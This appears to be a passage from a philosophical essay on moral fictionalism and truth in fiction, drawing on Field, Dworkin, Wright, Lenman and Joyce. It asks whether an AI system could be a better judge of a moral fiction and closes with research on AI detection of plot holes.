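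People could then confirm the result within a day, although nobody could have read the proof in that time. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it. Experts had already written the hypothesis in Lean and checked that the wording was right, so the communities only had to confirm that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people ran the code, and several checking programs, written by different people, accepted the proof. Two of these programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound.

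Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A much shorter version, of about 76,000 lines, passed his checks a few days later. He has been writing an explanation for human readers with help from AI systems but has not finished it. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true in the story but do not yet have a full explanation of why.

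This was possible because the axioms are explicit, the rules of inference are fixed, and the checking programs do not depend on whoever found the proof. Nobody had to trust Claude's or Alpöge's judgement. If Claude had made a mistake in one of the 17 million lines, the checkers would have rejected the proof.

We could write the two-rule moral fiction in Lean as well. A computer could then take a description of Ben's spiteful attack on Carl and confirm that the attack is wrong in the fiction. But somebody would have to check that the code means what the group meant by its rules, which Lean can't do.

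Even mathematicians can get this wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no whole numbers above zero satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false, though Lean would still accept it as meaningful. A mathematician who knows Lean can spot the problem in two lines of code. By contrast, one formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the post's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

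In the moral case, this step would often contain the whole dispute. To put rule 1 into Lean, we would have to define "injure", and our definition would determine whether the neighbour injured Ann by telling her attacker where she was. The computer could certify the verdict only after we had settled that disagreement ourselves. By contrast, mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means even though no one has proved it.

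### The continuum hypothesis

Mathematics also has questions that nobody can answer from the accepted axioms. Two infinite sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers, the numbers we can write as decimals, than whole numbers. The *continuum hypothesis* is his conjecture that no set of real numbers has a size in between. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, neither the hypothesis nor its negation follows from them, so even a perfect reasoner could not derive an answer from them.

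If the story of mathematics contains only what follows from accepted axioms, as Field and Leng hold, it includes neither the continuum hypothesis nor its negation. The same kind of gap caused Rosen's problem for fictionalists about possible worlds. In a mailing-list message, *Re: LEM and determinate truth value*, Field (1998) wrote that the hypothesis has no determinate truth value, but that we can still assert that either it holds or it doesn't. Roughly, he counts a claim as determinately true if it is true on every acceptable interpretation of the words, much as we might consider every completion of a moral fiction. He added that mathematicians would not have to change anything they do.

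Balaguer (2009), in *Fictionalism, Theft, and the Story of Mathematics*, thinks Field leaves too much out of the story of mathematics. Suppose somebody proposes a new axiom about sets, every mathematician finds it obvious, and the continuum hypothesis follows from it and the old axioms. Mathematicians would say they had discovered that the hypothesis was correct all along. Field would have to say that it became true in the story only when they adopted the axiom.

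Balaguer therefore defines the story differently. In his version, the story is that mathematical objects of the kind platonists believe in really exist, and a claim is true in the story if it would have been true had such objects existed. Fictionalists can then use any argument that a platonist could give for the continuum hypothesis. Balaguer calls this "theft-over-honest-toil" fictionalism.

This does not guarantee an answer either. Balaguer prefers the version of platonism on which mathematical objects of every logically possible kind exist. Some of them would fit the continuum hypothesis and others would not, so the answer would depend on which ones mathematicians have in mind when they talk about sets. If nothing they think or say determines this, the question is still open.

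A moral fictionalist could use the same strategy. She could say that the content of the moral fiction is that there are moral facts of the kind moral realists believe in, and then borrow the realists' arguments about the settlers. If someone discovered a principle that everybody found obvious, and it implied that the settlers act wrongly, she could say that this had been true in the fiction all along. That seems natural, and it would let a judge discover moral truths in the fiction that nobody had deliberately put there.

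But realists disagree about *which* moral facts there are, and a utilitarian would reach different verdicts from a deontologist. Mathematicians can handle this sort of variety by studying both sets that fit the continuum hypothesis and sets that don't. The settlers have to either have children or not, so they need to know which moral facts belong to their fiction. And if Joyce is right that moral facts are impossible, we face the problem of impossible fictions again when we ask what would be true if there were moral facts.

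### Why deduction is safer in mathematics

Leng thinks that moral fictionalists have worse answers than mathematical fictionalists about what their fiction is for and why it works. For one thing, moral fictionalists don't agree on what it is for. Nolan and colleagues suggest that moral language lets us imply things about the non-moral world that would be hard to put in other words, as mathematical language does. Their example is the claim that some farmers' property rights have outweighed the rights of the environment. Leng observes that the only non-moral consequence they draw from this is that there are farmers, which we can know without a theory of property rights.

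Nolan and colleagues also suggest that a shared moral fiction helps people coordinate. Leng asks why people should not simply toss coins instead. A coin toss would be a fine way to decide which side of the road to drive on, but a farmer who lost his land that way might well refuse to leave it. A moral fiction could do better than coins because people can give each other reasons within it. Still, Leng is right that someone needs to show that a particular moral fiction would have this effect.

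Her main point is that moral fictionalists have nothing like conservativeness to rely on. They need some comparable assurance that reasoning within the fiction will serve the purpose people adopted it for.

Kalderon thinks the purpose of the moral fiction is to express feelings and attitudes. Suppose someone accepts that lying is wrong, and that if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong. According to the fiction, it follows that getting your little brother to lie is wrong. But if she accepted the premises only to express attitudes, it is unclear why she should have the attitude that goes with the conclusion. Kalderon replies that accepting the second premise means endorsing a tendency to feel one way about the brother's lie if one feels that way about lying. Leng thinks this might work, but she doubts that Kalderon gains anything by bringing in a fiction, because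 Simon Blackburn says something similar in defence of a rival view, on which moral language expresses attitudes without any fiction.

Joyce thinks the moral fiction's purpose is to help people act in their own long-term interest, and Leng argues that Joyce can't offer the assurance. Joyce accepts that the fiction will be bad advice for a few people, such as Gyges, the shepherd in an ancient story who can steal without being caught because his ring makes him invisible. Leng also claims that if the fiction were good advice for everyone, Joyce would lose his objection to categorical reasons. That goes too far, because if honesty happened to serve everyone's desires, each person's reason to be honest would still depend on those desires. But the exceptions do show that a correct deduction in Joyce's fiction can lead someone to act against the fiction's purpose.

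This makes a judge who is very good at deduction less valuable. In a fiction like Jaquet's, a judge could reason correctly that it is wrong to lie to the murderer at the door, and a person who followed this verdict might get the victim killed. Jaquet could answer that strict rules do more good overall. But a more powerful reasoner would find consequences of the rules that nobody had thought of when choosing them, and we have least reason to expect those to be useful. We don't have this worry in mathematics, where we can let a machine deduce 17 million lines and use the result.

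Leng concludes that people who can't believe in moral facts might do better to give up moral talk or to treat it as expressing attitudes. She ends by suggesting that we may not have to stop believing in moral facts. She argues that we trust science because it is the result of our best collective efforts to work out what to believe, and that we should trust our moral standards too, because they are the result of similar efforts to work out how to act. The comparison is weaker than she suggests, because scientists have thrown out many theories after their predictions failed, and we have no equally clear way to tell when a moral standard has failed. But if she is right, a better moral judge would know more moral truths, and we would not need the fiction to explain what it was better at.

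### Three ways to argue about David Copperfield

The philosopher of law Ronald Dworkin used fiction to argue that hard legal cases can have right answers. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and people disagree about whether signing on a Sunday makes it sacrilegious. Few of the legislators had thought about this question when they voted, and they are now equally divided on it. The case may seem to have no right answer, so that the judge must simply choose.

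Dworkin compares this to a game in which scholars discuss Dickens's David Copperfield as if he were a real person. They could play by any of three sets of rules.

1. A claim about David is true if Dickens stated it, or stated something that would be inconsistent with denying it. It is false if Dickens denied it, or stated something inconsistent with it.
2. A claim is also true if a real person with the features that David has under the first rules would very probably fit it, and false if such a person would very probably not.
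3. A claim is also true if it fits what is already established better than its negation does, because it gives a more satisfying explanation of why David is as he is, or of what he says and does.

Under the first rules, as under D'Alessandro's explicitism, many questions have no answer. The second rules settle more of them, and would make it true that Harry Potter has his own teeth. The third rules can settle questions about an unusual person in unusual circumstances, when we have no statistics to rely on. Dworkin's example is a claim about David's relationship with his friend Steerforth that Dickens neither made nor ruled out. If the claim explains David's later thoughts and actions better than its negation does, it is true under the third rules, although it doesn't follow from anything in the novel.

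Dickens's words are the same in all three games, so the number of questions with answers depends on the rules as well as the text. Dworkin thinks literary critics often play something close to the third game, and that lawyers do too. On his account, Tom's contract is valid if the best justification of the settled law gives a better case for its validity than against it. He adds that it is a fact about lawyers' practice which rules they follow. Fictionalists who think we already treat morality as a fiction would similarly have to find out which rules we use, but those who want us to adopt a new fiction could choose the third game's rules.

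Dworkin then imagines that a sceptical philosopher visits the scholars and tells them there are no facts about which interpretation fits best, at least when reasonable people disagree. Dworkin replies that the scholars often agree, and that even when they don't, they can usually tell a good argument for the other side from a bad one. If the philosopher joined in for a while, he would probably start to find some interpretations better than others and give reasons for thinking so, and he could then hardly insist that nobody has such reasons.

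The philosopher might answer that the scholars' opinions come from their personalities and not from facts about fit. Dworkin imagines a machine that could predict each scholar's answers from his blood chemistry but could not do the same for astronomers arguing about Jupiter's moons. He thinks this would show at most that the game does not add to our knowledge of the external world. The scholars would still have the reasons they had learned to recognise through training and reflection. If the game served its purpose, they would not need to change how they played it.

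This reply suits fictionalists, because they never said that the moral fiction described the external world. But it makes right answers depend on training. If scholars at another university had learned to value different kinds of explanation, they might find a different interpretation better, and Dworkin's argument gives us no way to say which group is mistaken. A judge who is excellent by the standards of the community that trained them could therefore be poor by those of a neighbouring one.

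### When two readings fit equally well

One objection is that two interpretations might fit a text equally well, and Dworkin agrees that this can happen. Nothing in the novel makes it more or less likely that David has type-A blood, so under the third rules, as in Lewis's account of Holmes, it is neither true nor false that he has it. Whether such ties occur depends on how much the author tells us and on the kind of question we ask. Even a very long novel would give little evidence about David's blood type, because people of every character and history have type-A blood.

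Dworkin expects ties to be common in legal systems with few settled rules. He thinks they will be "so rare as to be exotic" in a modern system, which has a huge body of statutes and past decisions. He means that lawyers will rarely agree that two theories fit the law equally well, not that they will rarely disagree.

The two-rule fiction shows how a small body of rules can leave a moral question unsettled. Suppose one interpreter thinks the rules exist to prevent suffering, and another thinks they exist to give people control over what happens to them. If the first is right, the settlers seem to act wrongly. But the first interpreter can't easily explain why rule 1 exempts injuries to people who have consented, since a broken arm hurts just as much with consent. The second can explain both this exemption and why promises matter so much. The second interpretation therefore fits the rules better,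 but it doesn't settle whether the settlers act wrongly. Their children have no say in whether they are born, yet before they are born there is nobody whose control the settlers could take away. Critics and defenders of the settlers could each develop the second interpretation in their own favour, and two rules are not enough to show which version is better.

The morality people have inherited is much richer, and an interpretation would have to fit all of it. Dworkin's argument gives some reason to think that a fiction based on this morality would settle far more questions than its rules strictly settle. Ordinary moral argument also looks a good deal like his third game, because people compare a new case with cases they are sure about and ask which principle best explains their verdicts.

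But even if ties are rare among moral questions as a whole, they could be common among hard cases. Suppose only one moral question in a thousand is a tie, and only two in a thousand are hard cases. If all the ties are hard cases, half the hard cases are ties. A question is more likely to divide informed people if there is nearly as much to say on one side as on the other, so we should expect to find ties among the hard cases. The fact that lawyers seldom agree that a case is tied doesn't show that few cases are, since each side may be giving more weight to the considerations it cares about.

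It may also be impossible to rank two interpretations even though they aren't tied. One might fit more of our settled moral views, while the other fits the views we hold most firmly. Dworkin mentions this only briefly, as a "more problematic type of indeterminacy", but it seems more likely than an exact tie.

When two theories fit the law equally well, lawyers have a second test for choosing between them. Dworkin thinks the better theory is the one that comes closer to capturing the rights people really have. Guest (2016) explains in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis* that Dworkin regards law as a branch of morality and believes there are moral truths, even though nobody can demonstrate them the way scientists demonstrate theirs. Error theorists don't believe there are moral truths. Dworkin notes that moral sceptics will get nothing from the second test, so for them a case that can't be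 settled by fit has no right answer.

A moral fictionalist can't replace the second test with an appeal to what is right according to the fiction, because the settled parts of the fiction have already counted towards fit and the unsettled parts are what the two interpretations disagree about. She could instead prefer the more useful of two interpretations that fit equally well. This would break many ties, but people who want different things from the fiction would often break them differently.

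### Which of the two a moral fiction resembles

Parts of a moral fiction can be like mathematics. When a verdict follows from precise shared beliefs, a human or machine judge can write out the steps and anybody can check them. But we don't have agreed axioms that would settle hard cases, and when we try to write some, we end up arguing about what words like "injure" should mean.

For most questions, then, a moral fiction is more like the scholars' third game. Dworkin makes a related point about the legal rule that whatever is not prohibited is permitted. He thinks the rule may fairly describe the law when legislators write a whole set of rules for something it had never covered, but not when judges develop an area case by case, as they did with much of the law of negligence. Our inherited morality developed more in the second way, so a closure rule would misdescribe it. We would do better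 to ask which verdict fits the cases we have already settled.

In the scholars' game, there can be answers that nobody has thought of, and some players can be better than others at finding them. An AI system can write an interpretation of *David Copperfield* in seconds, but nobody has a program that can certify it. A reader may recognise a good interpretation that she could never have come up with herself, but she has to rely on her own sense of what fits, and in hard cases people often disagree about what fits.

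## What being better at the moral fiction could mean

If mathematical fictionalists are right, a mathematician who proves a theorem and a critic who explains why a character lied are both working out what is true in a fiction. Few people are good at both jobs. "Better at the moral fiction" could also name several different abilities. A judge might be better than other people at

1. deducing what follows from the fiction's rules,
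2. knowing the non-moral facts of a case,
3. knowing what the community openly believes,
4. filling in what the fiction leaves open,
5. choosing which fiction to adopt, or
6. recognising when the fiction is silent.

An AI system could be far better than people at some of these and no better at others, depending partly on whether there is a right answer to find. Theories of fiction differ on whether there is one.

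### Six abilities

Two hundred years ago, someone might have argued in the House of Commons that women should have the same right to vote as men. Lenman (2023), in *Reasons for pretending and pretend reasons*, gives this as an example of someone appealing to a shared morality when nearly everyone who shares it disagrees with them. Probably nobody else in the chamber would have recognised the claim as part of their morality. But the speaker could have replied that they would agree if they thought hard about what their own principles committed them to.

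If those principles implied that women should vote, then it was already true in their moral fiction that women should vote, and *deduction* could have revealed it. On almost every theory of fiction, such answers exist whether or not any judge has found them. Even D'Alessandro's explicitism counts as true whatever follows from a story's explicit statements. The exception is Badura and Berto's theory, because it uses impossible worlds, which need not obey logic.

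An AI system could clearly be better than people at deduction, since nobody could have read all the steps in Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But if someone had shown the members of Parliament that a principle about taxpayers' rights implied votes for women, they could have replied, as mathematicians can't, that they had only ever meant male taxpayers. The deduction would have shown that they could not keep both the principle as stated and their opposition to women's votes, but not which to give up.

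*Knowing the facts* of a case requires no moral views. Suppose children pretend the tree stumps in a wood are bears. A stump hidden in the bushes is a bear in their game, although none of them has seen it. Hussain (2004) points out in *The Return of Moral Fictionalism* that rules of generation let real facts make things true in a fiction, and that this could explain why moral verdicts depend on non-moral facts.

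These facts do not depend on the judge. Analysis 1 and the reality principle bring them into the fiction directly. Under Analysis 2, a verdict can still follow from them even if the community had never heard of lead poisoning and so had no shared belief that lead paint hurts children. People use a moral fiction to judge real nurseries, so they can include what the paint actually does in their description of the case. An AI system that knew more toxicology than anyone in the community would get more of these verdicts right, and so would a toxicologist who had no interest in morality but had been told the rules.

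Under Analysis 2, a judge also has to *know what the community openly believes*. The answer depends on the community's opinion rather than the judge's. An AI system can read far more of what people have written than any historian can, which should help. But Analysis 2 uses beliefs that everyone holds and expects everyone else to hold, such as the belief that it is fine to pour a cup of coffee, and people seldom write these down.

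A fiction that uses the beliefs of people alive now has another difficulty. If most of them consulted the same AI system, they might come to share its opinions, and the system would then be right only because people had believed it. Using the beliefs of a past generation would avoid this problem, since those beliefs can no longer change.

*Filling in* a fiction is the ability whose status as a skill depends most on which theory is right. On Lewis's view, a judge who gives a verdict on a question the fiction leaves open, such as the one about the settlers, has made it up. Blumberg and Holguín think the question has an answer that nobody can know. On Dworkin's best-fit reading, a judge can discover the answer by finding the verdict that best explains the cases people have already settled, and an AI system might be very good at this.

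Theories of truth in fiction don't help with choosing a fiction, because all of them start from a story that somebody has already picked. The right choice depends on what people want. Once they have settled that, the choice depends on the effects of adopting each fiction, which are ordinary facts that an AI system might predict much better than people do.

Lenman argues that a group can't settle what it wants without first answering moral questions. Joyce, like Nolan and colleagues, treats the choice as a practical one that people can make by comparing advantages and disadvantages. But to do this for a group, someone has to combine different people's preferences, and so decide whose count and by how much. Lenman asks about children too young to have a say, people not yet born, foreigners and animals. If the group gives everyone's preferences equal weight and adds them up, it is relying on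 utilitarianism, a moral theory that many people reject. Jaquet's choosers, who don't know which people they will turn out to be, rely on a similar assumption.

The members could bargain instead, each pressing for the fiction that suited them best. Lenman expects that people who chose purely for themselves would have trouble with free riders, who benefit from rules they don't follow. Even if the members solved that problem, bargaining would avoid his objection only by giving up the idea of a right choice. An AI system might predict what they would agree on, or propose a deal none of them had thought of. But it could not discover which fiction the group *should* adopt, because there would be no answer beyond whatever the members agreed to.

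*Recognising silence* requires a separate method. One derivation is enough to show that a fiction settles a question, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. To establish that the fiction is silent on whether the settlers act wrongly, a judge can describe two completions consistent with everything in it and show that they do so in only one. Set theorists did something similar for the continuum hypothesis by describing two universes of sets that obey the standard axioms, one where the hypothesis holds and one where it fails.

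Under Analysis 0, two such completions prove that the fiction leaves the question open. Under Analyses 1 and 2, the judge also has to show that neither departs further from the actual world, or from what the community believes. On the best-fit reading, the judge has to show that neither explains the settled cases better, which is harder still. An AI system might be better than people at constructing completions and at searching for derivations before giving up. But a judge that can produce a plausible argument for any verdict may mistake an answer it invented for one already in the fiction.

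### An argument that no judge is better where it matters

With only deduction and factual knowledge, an AI system could answer many moral questions better than people do. A sceptic might reply that nobody wants help with these questions.

1. One judge can be better than another only at questions whose answers do not depend on the judge.
2. The moral questions on which we want a better judge are hard cases.
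3. In hard cases, the moral fiction is silent.
4. So no judge is better than another where it matters.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on how much independence it requires. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, gives the example of a frozen pond. The ice may lead someone to believe the pond has frozen, but it also drives the goldfish towards the bottom, makes people slip and brings a thermometer on the surface to zero. Wright finds it hard to think of anything a moral obligation explains unless somebody first recognises the obligation.

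Some people are better judges of jokes than others, since one person can miss a joke that other people get. Yet a situation can't be hilarious if human beings could never, even in principle, find it funny. Judges can therefore be better about things that aren't facts like the ice, so the lack of such facts about morality doesn't rule out better judges of it.

Wright suggests that truth in such subjects could be *superassertibility*. A claim is superassertible if some body of information justifies it and it stays justified however much that information is extended or improved. The standards of justification are the ones people already use when they argue about the subject. A moral claim could then be true because it would stay justified through all further moral argument, without matching anything like the ice. Its truth would depend on human standards, but any individual judge could still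 get it wrong. Premise 1 can't reasonably require more independence than this, and many questions about a moral fiction have answers that are independent in this way.

Wright's account also limits how much better a judge could be. It applies only to subjects in which people could recognise every truth. An AI system might reach moral truths sooner than people, including some they would otherwise have missed, but careful people would have to be able to see in the end that its verdicts were justified. If it condemned the settlers for reasons that no human being could appreciate, its verdict would not be true on this account.

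Premise 2 leaves out cases in which nearly everyone agrees on the wrong answer. In Lenman's House of Commons, the speaker was probably alone on votes for women, so the issue hardly divided the House, but a better judge would have been more useful there than in most disputes. People also need help with easy questions when they are too involved to answer them fairly. A father settling a fight between his son and a neighbour's child may know the rules and still favour his son.

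Premise 3 is doubtful because people find many disputes hard for reasons unrelated to the fiction's silence. Wright accepts that moral disagreements often come from confused thinking, ignorance of the facts or prejudice. Suppose two people agree that it is wrong to execute murderers unless this prevents other murders, but disagree about whether it does. They might argue for years, and both would call the question hard. Their moral fiction already has a rule that settles it, but they lack evidence about how executions affect murder rates. Other disputes may continue because nobody has noticed a long chain of reasoning from principles that both sides accept.

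The sceptic could answer that these people are not fully informed, so their dispute is not a hard case. That reply protects premise 3 but weakens premise 2, because people who disagree about the death penalty want a better judge whether or not their dispute meets a philosopher's definition of a hard case.

Some disputes would probably remain however much people knew. Wright's examples include the moral status of animals and the ethics of suicide and mercy killing, where it seems people can disagree without anyone being irrational or ignorant. In a critical study of Wright's work, the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that even disputes like these involve a mistake of some kind. He reasoned that if one person thinks rhubarb is disgusting and another thinks it is delicious, they can't both be right, since rhubarb would then be both.

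Wright (1994), in *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, replies that this does not follow. Getting from "they are not both right" to "one of them in particular is wrong" requires assuming that each opinion is definitely either true or untrue, which is what is in dispute for opinions about taste. He adds that an argument much like Williamson's would imply that somebody is wrong whenever two people disagree about whether a borderline shade is red or purple, although either word is acceptable there.

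Wright's reply is even more convincing for fiction. If one reader says Holmes has an even number of hairs and another says he has an odd number, they can't both be right, and on Lewis's view neither is. So a conflict between two verdicts on the settlers is no reason to think that the moral fiction contains one of them.

The best-fit reading does supply a reason, since one verdict can explain the settled cases better than the other even if informed people never agree which one does. Premise 3 is then false of many hard cases, though it may still be true of those where the two verdicts fit equally well. (Blumberg and Holguín would deny premise 3 too, but this is no help to someone who wants a better judge, because nobody can know the answers they believe in.)

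Even where the fiction leaves a question open, the sceptic's conclusion does not follow. Suppose two friends have argued about the settlers for years, each convinced that the other has missed something. A judge who described two completions of their shared morality, and showed that neither fits it better, would tell them something true that neither knew. They could then stop looking for the answer and decide how to live with the disagreement. The sceptic can conclude only that, where the fiction leaves a question open, no judge's *verdict* is more accurate than anyone else's.

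### Whether a fiction with right answers is still a fiction

If a moral fiction settles so many questions, it is less clear why we should call it a fiction. In *Truth in Ethics*, Wright raises this problem for error theorists who want to keep moral talk. They usually propose that moral talk should aim at something other than truth, just as Field proposes that mathematics need only be conservative. They then need a way to tell acceptable moral claims from unacceptable ones, even though they think none of them is true. Wright asks why we shouldn't call the acceptable claims true if people already draw this distinction when they argue about morality.

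He thinks truth may consist in different things in different subjects, as identity does. A material object remains the same object if it follows a continuous path through space and time, while two lines have the same direction if they are parallel. The word "same" has one meaning in both cases. "True" might likewise mean the same in physics and in ethics, even if claims in physics are true because they match the world and moral claims are true because they are superassertible.

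The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* (2011) also applies the objection to Joyce's proposal that we start to pretend. If people started pretending and it worked as well as he hopes, they would have a useful standard for judging moral claims. They could then call the claims that met it true and would no longer need to think of themselves as pretending.

Put so generally, the objection seems to make novels true as well. George Eliot's *Middlemarch* also has a standard of correctness, since readers can be right or wrong about what happens in it. In his reply to Williamson, Wright says that a statement in the novel would be true only if such a town and such people really existed, and that the statement's fitting the novel is no reason at all to think they did. Similarly, someone might know the whole legend of Eldorado, the city of gold, without knowing anything about a real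 city.

An error theorist who thinks morality is like Eldorado has to show that the truth of moral claims also depends on something outside the practice of making them. People who believed the legend obviously believed in a real city. Wright thinks it is much harder to show that people who condemn theft are committed to anything so strange that philosophers could prove it doesn't exist.

Lenman thinks they are not. He describes a house where people have lived for generations under shared rules about things like chores and violence, which they discuss and sometimes change at regular meetings. Some philosophers arrive and tell them that the rules rest on a false metaphysical assumption. The residents can reply that they never needed the assumption, because they keep the rules to live together peacefully and on fair terms. Lenman points out that Mackie, after arguing in the first part of his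 book that there are no objective values, went on to work out a moral system that looks very much like ordinary morality.

Lenman also presents fictionalists with a dilemma about their reasons for pretending. If those reasons are only part of the pretence, nobody has a reason to take it up. If they are real, people already have reasons to follow the rules and don't have to pretend. Suppose we should adopt whichever rules would produce the most well-being on average. He says that we can then simply follow them, and that it would be odd to also pretend that their authority comes from somewhere more mysterious.

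One of Joyce's examples, which Hussain quotes, suggests a reply. Someone who wants to exercise after a lifetime of laziness makes it a strict rule that he *must* do fifty sit-ups every day. His real reason for adopting the rule is only that he wants to be fit, and missing one day would hardly affect his fitness. If he thought about the rule in those terms, he would keep making exceptions. So a person can have a real reason to pretend that he has no choice. Lenman could answer that a firm resolution would work just as well without any pretence, a claim psychologists could test.

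Hussain himself objects that fictionalists have not explained what they want us to pretend. We know what it is to pretend that Santa Claus will bring presents, because we can say what Santa Claus is supposed to be like. It is harder to say what an act would be like if it really were wrong. Hussain considers the suggestion that we pretend that actions give us orders, so that a kind act calls out "Do me!" But we could pretend this without thinking that we ought to obey. If we also pretend that we ought to obey, we are relying on the idea of "ought", which the pretence was supposed to explain.

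On Joyce's account of practical reasons, you have a reason to do something, roughly, if a fully informed and rational version of you would want you to do it. Moral claims are mistaken because they imply that you have such a reason whatever you actually want. Hussain doubts that thinking about what that idealised version would want would help anyone resist temptation. A hunter who is too tired to look after his child may not care what an idealised version of himself would want. Joyce uses phrases like "must-be-doneness" to explain why moral thoughts are so effective, but Hussain says these phrases only label what needs explaining.

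The gap matters because people could instead redefine "wrong" so that their moral claims were true. Hussain's example is a theory of Peter Railton's. In a simplified version, an act is right if it does the most good overall, counting each person equally, and what is good for people depends on what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed and rational. Murder is very plausibly wrong in this sense, so people could simply believe that it is. A fictionalist therefore has to show that pretending murder is wrong in the old sense would restrain people better than believing it is wrong in the new one. Hussain doesn't see how anyone could show this without saying what the old sense is.

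Hussain does not claim that fictionalism cannot work, and his objection barely weakens the idea of a better judge. People can know which acts are wrong in a fiction without being able to say what wrongness is, just as the explorer could learn which objects were *tapu* even if no islander could explain what the pollution was. If people redefined "wrong" in Railton's way, an AI system that knew more about what was good for people would therefore know more about what was wrong.

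Fictionalists reply to Wright and Lenman that when we make moral claims, we assert an authority that no standard of ours could have. Lenman quotes Joyce's example of a murderer who wanted to kill his victim, doesn't regret it and even wanted to be caught. We still judge that he ought not to have done it. On Joyce's view, part of what this judgement means is that the murderer had a categorical reason not to kill, one that held whatever he wanted. Joyce also thinks that nobody has such reasons. The rules of Lenman's house may be excellent, but if the murderer cares about nothing they protect, they give him no reason to obey, just as the rules of chess give no reasons to someone who isn't playing.

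*In Defence of Error Theory* (Daly and Liggins 2010) applies a similar idea to superassertibility. According to error theorists, one of the standards of moral talk is that nobody should make a moral claim unless there are objective values. The information that there are no such values would then count against every moral claim, so none would be superassertible.

Wright holds that charity requires us to avoid interpreting people as massively mistaken if we can. Daly and Liggins answer that we may attribute false beliefs to people as long as we can explain why they have them, and that widespread true belief needs explaining just as much. They also warn against objections to error theory that would protect astrology and palmistry, since everyone should be an error theorist about those. Astrologers have elaborate standards too, but meeting them does not make a horoscope true. Wright could reply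 that astrologers plainly make a claim about how the planets affect people's lives, so astrology is like the legend of Eldorado.

The dispute is therefore about whether ordinary moral claims assert the authority Joyce describes. Lenman denies that they do. When he says that the murderer acted wrongly, he expresses his acceptance of a code that forbids murder and demands that others accept it too. He can do both whatever the murderer wants. He quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who says that we can loathe a perfectly consistent Caligula and have every reason to lock him up, although on her view Caligula himself has no reason to change. Prinzing argues in *Metaethical Revisionism* that even if our moral concepts contain the error that error theorists describe, we can revise them to remove it.

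Joyce's example of the murderer shows that people apply moral standards to those who reject them. His argument also requires that people think those who reject the standards have a reason to comply, and the example doesn't show this. His reply to Wright is consistent, but it depends on a claim about the meaning of moral words that the example does not establish.

Wright concedes a lot to the fictionalist about authority. He says that if someone asks why they should bother to have correct moral opinions, the only answer is that correct opinions lead to better conduct, where "better" means *morally* better. That would not persuade the murderer. Suppose an AI system worked out, by deduction and a better grasp of the facts, that something most people do is wrong by the standards they share. Wright and a fictionalist could agree that the system was right about those standards and that its verdict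 gave the murderer no reason to care, but they would still disagree about whether the verdict was true.

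## What tests of AI systems measure

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) uses Lewis's theory to test whether AI systems notice plot holes. In one example, from *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, and reporters then try to find out what his last word meant. But if he was alone, nobody could have heard it. The film never states that a man who dies alone has no witnesses, but viewers know this and need it to spot the problem.

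In the simplest version of their definition, a claim in a story is a plot hole if the rest of the story implies it is false. This version misses cases like Kane's, so the full version also lets readers use their beliefs about the real world. This is close to Analysis 2, except that it uses the readers' beliefs instead of those of the author's community.

### How well models and people find plot holes

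Ahuja and colleagues made their flawed stories from old fairy tales, myths and other short fiction. A language model divided each story into three acts, picked a fact established in the first act, and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the later acts of the rewritten version. If the first act made the hero an only child, for example, a sister might appear in the second. At least three people checked each result, and 207 stories, about 70 per cent, passed. The researchers added 207 unaltered stories. The average length was 731 words.

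The easier task was to decide whether a story had a plot hole, and random guessing would be right half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 76 per cent of the time, as were nine English students on a sample of 50 stories. GPT-4o was right 64 per cent of the time, and many other models did little better than chance. The harder task was to identify the sentences that conflict. The students scored 0.68 out of 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.67, but these scores are less impressive than they look because always answering "no plot hole" would score 0.50.

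Longer stories were much harder. On a second set of stories averaging about 2,700 words, the best model was right 61 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56 per cent. Letting models reason for longer had mixed results. OpenAI's o3-mini produced over five times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest. Its accuracy in judging whether a story had a plot hole rose from 55 to 63 per cent, but its score for locating the hole fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved on both tasks when it could reason first.

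Students mostly overlooked details, while the models reported plot holes that weren't there, sometimes because a character was bluffing and sometimes because a fairy tale contained magic. The mistake about magic matters more here because it comes from applying a real-world fact that the genre excludes.

Models also introduced plot holes when they wrote. Ahuja and colleagues had several models summarise fairy tales or retell them in a modern setting, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the new versions for plot holes. Claude flagged 31 per cent of the original tales but at least 45 per cent of the summaries. For the retellings, the figure rose from 14 per cent to between 27 and 53 per cent, depending on the model. One summary kept a dragon's year-long sleep and his pursuit of the prince, but left out the brothers who woke him. Claude was wrong about a quarter of the time even on the test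 stories, so these figures are better evidence that plot holes increased than of how many there were.

Noticing a contradiction is also only part of knowing what is true in a story. A system can spot that Watson's wound moves from his shoulder to his leg without determining where he was wounded. Ahuja and colleagues mention the answers to that question given by Lewis and by Badura and Berto, but don't test whether models can apply either.

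### Newer models, unstated facts and invented rules

All these models are now old, and newer ones contradict themselves less. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used an AI checker to count the contradictions. GPT-4o, whose stories were much shorter than requested, averaged 0.71 contradictions per 10,000 words. GPT-5 averaged 0.11, or roughly one contradiction in every eleven stories.

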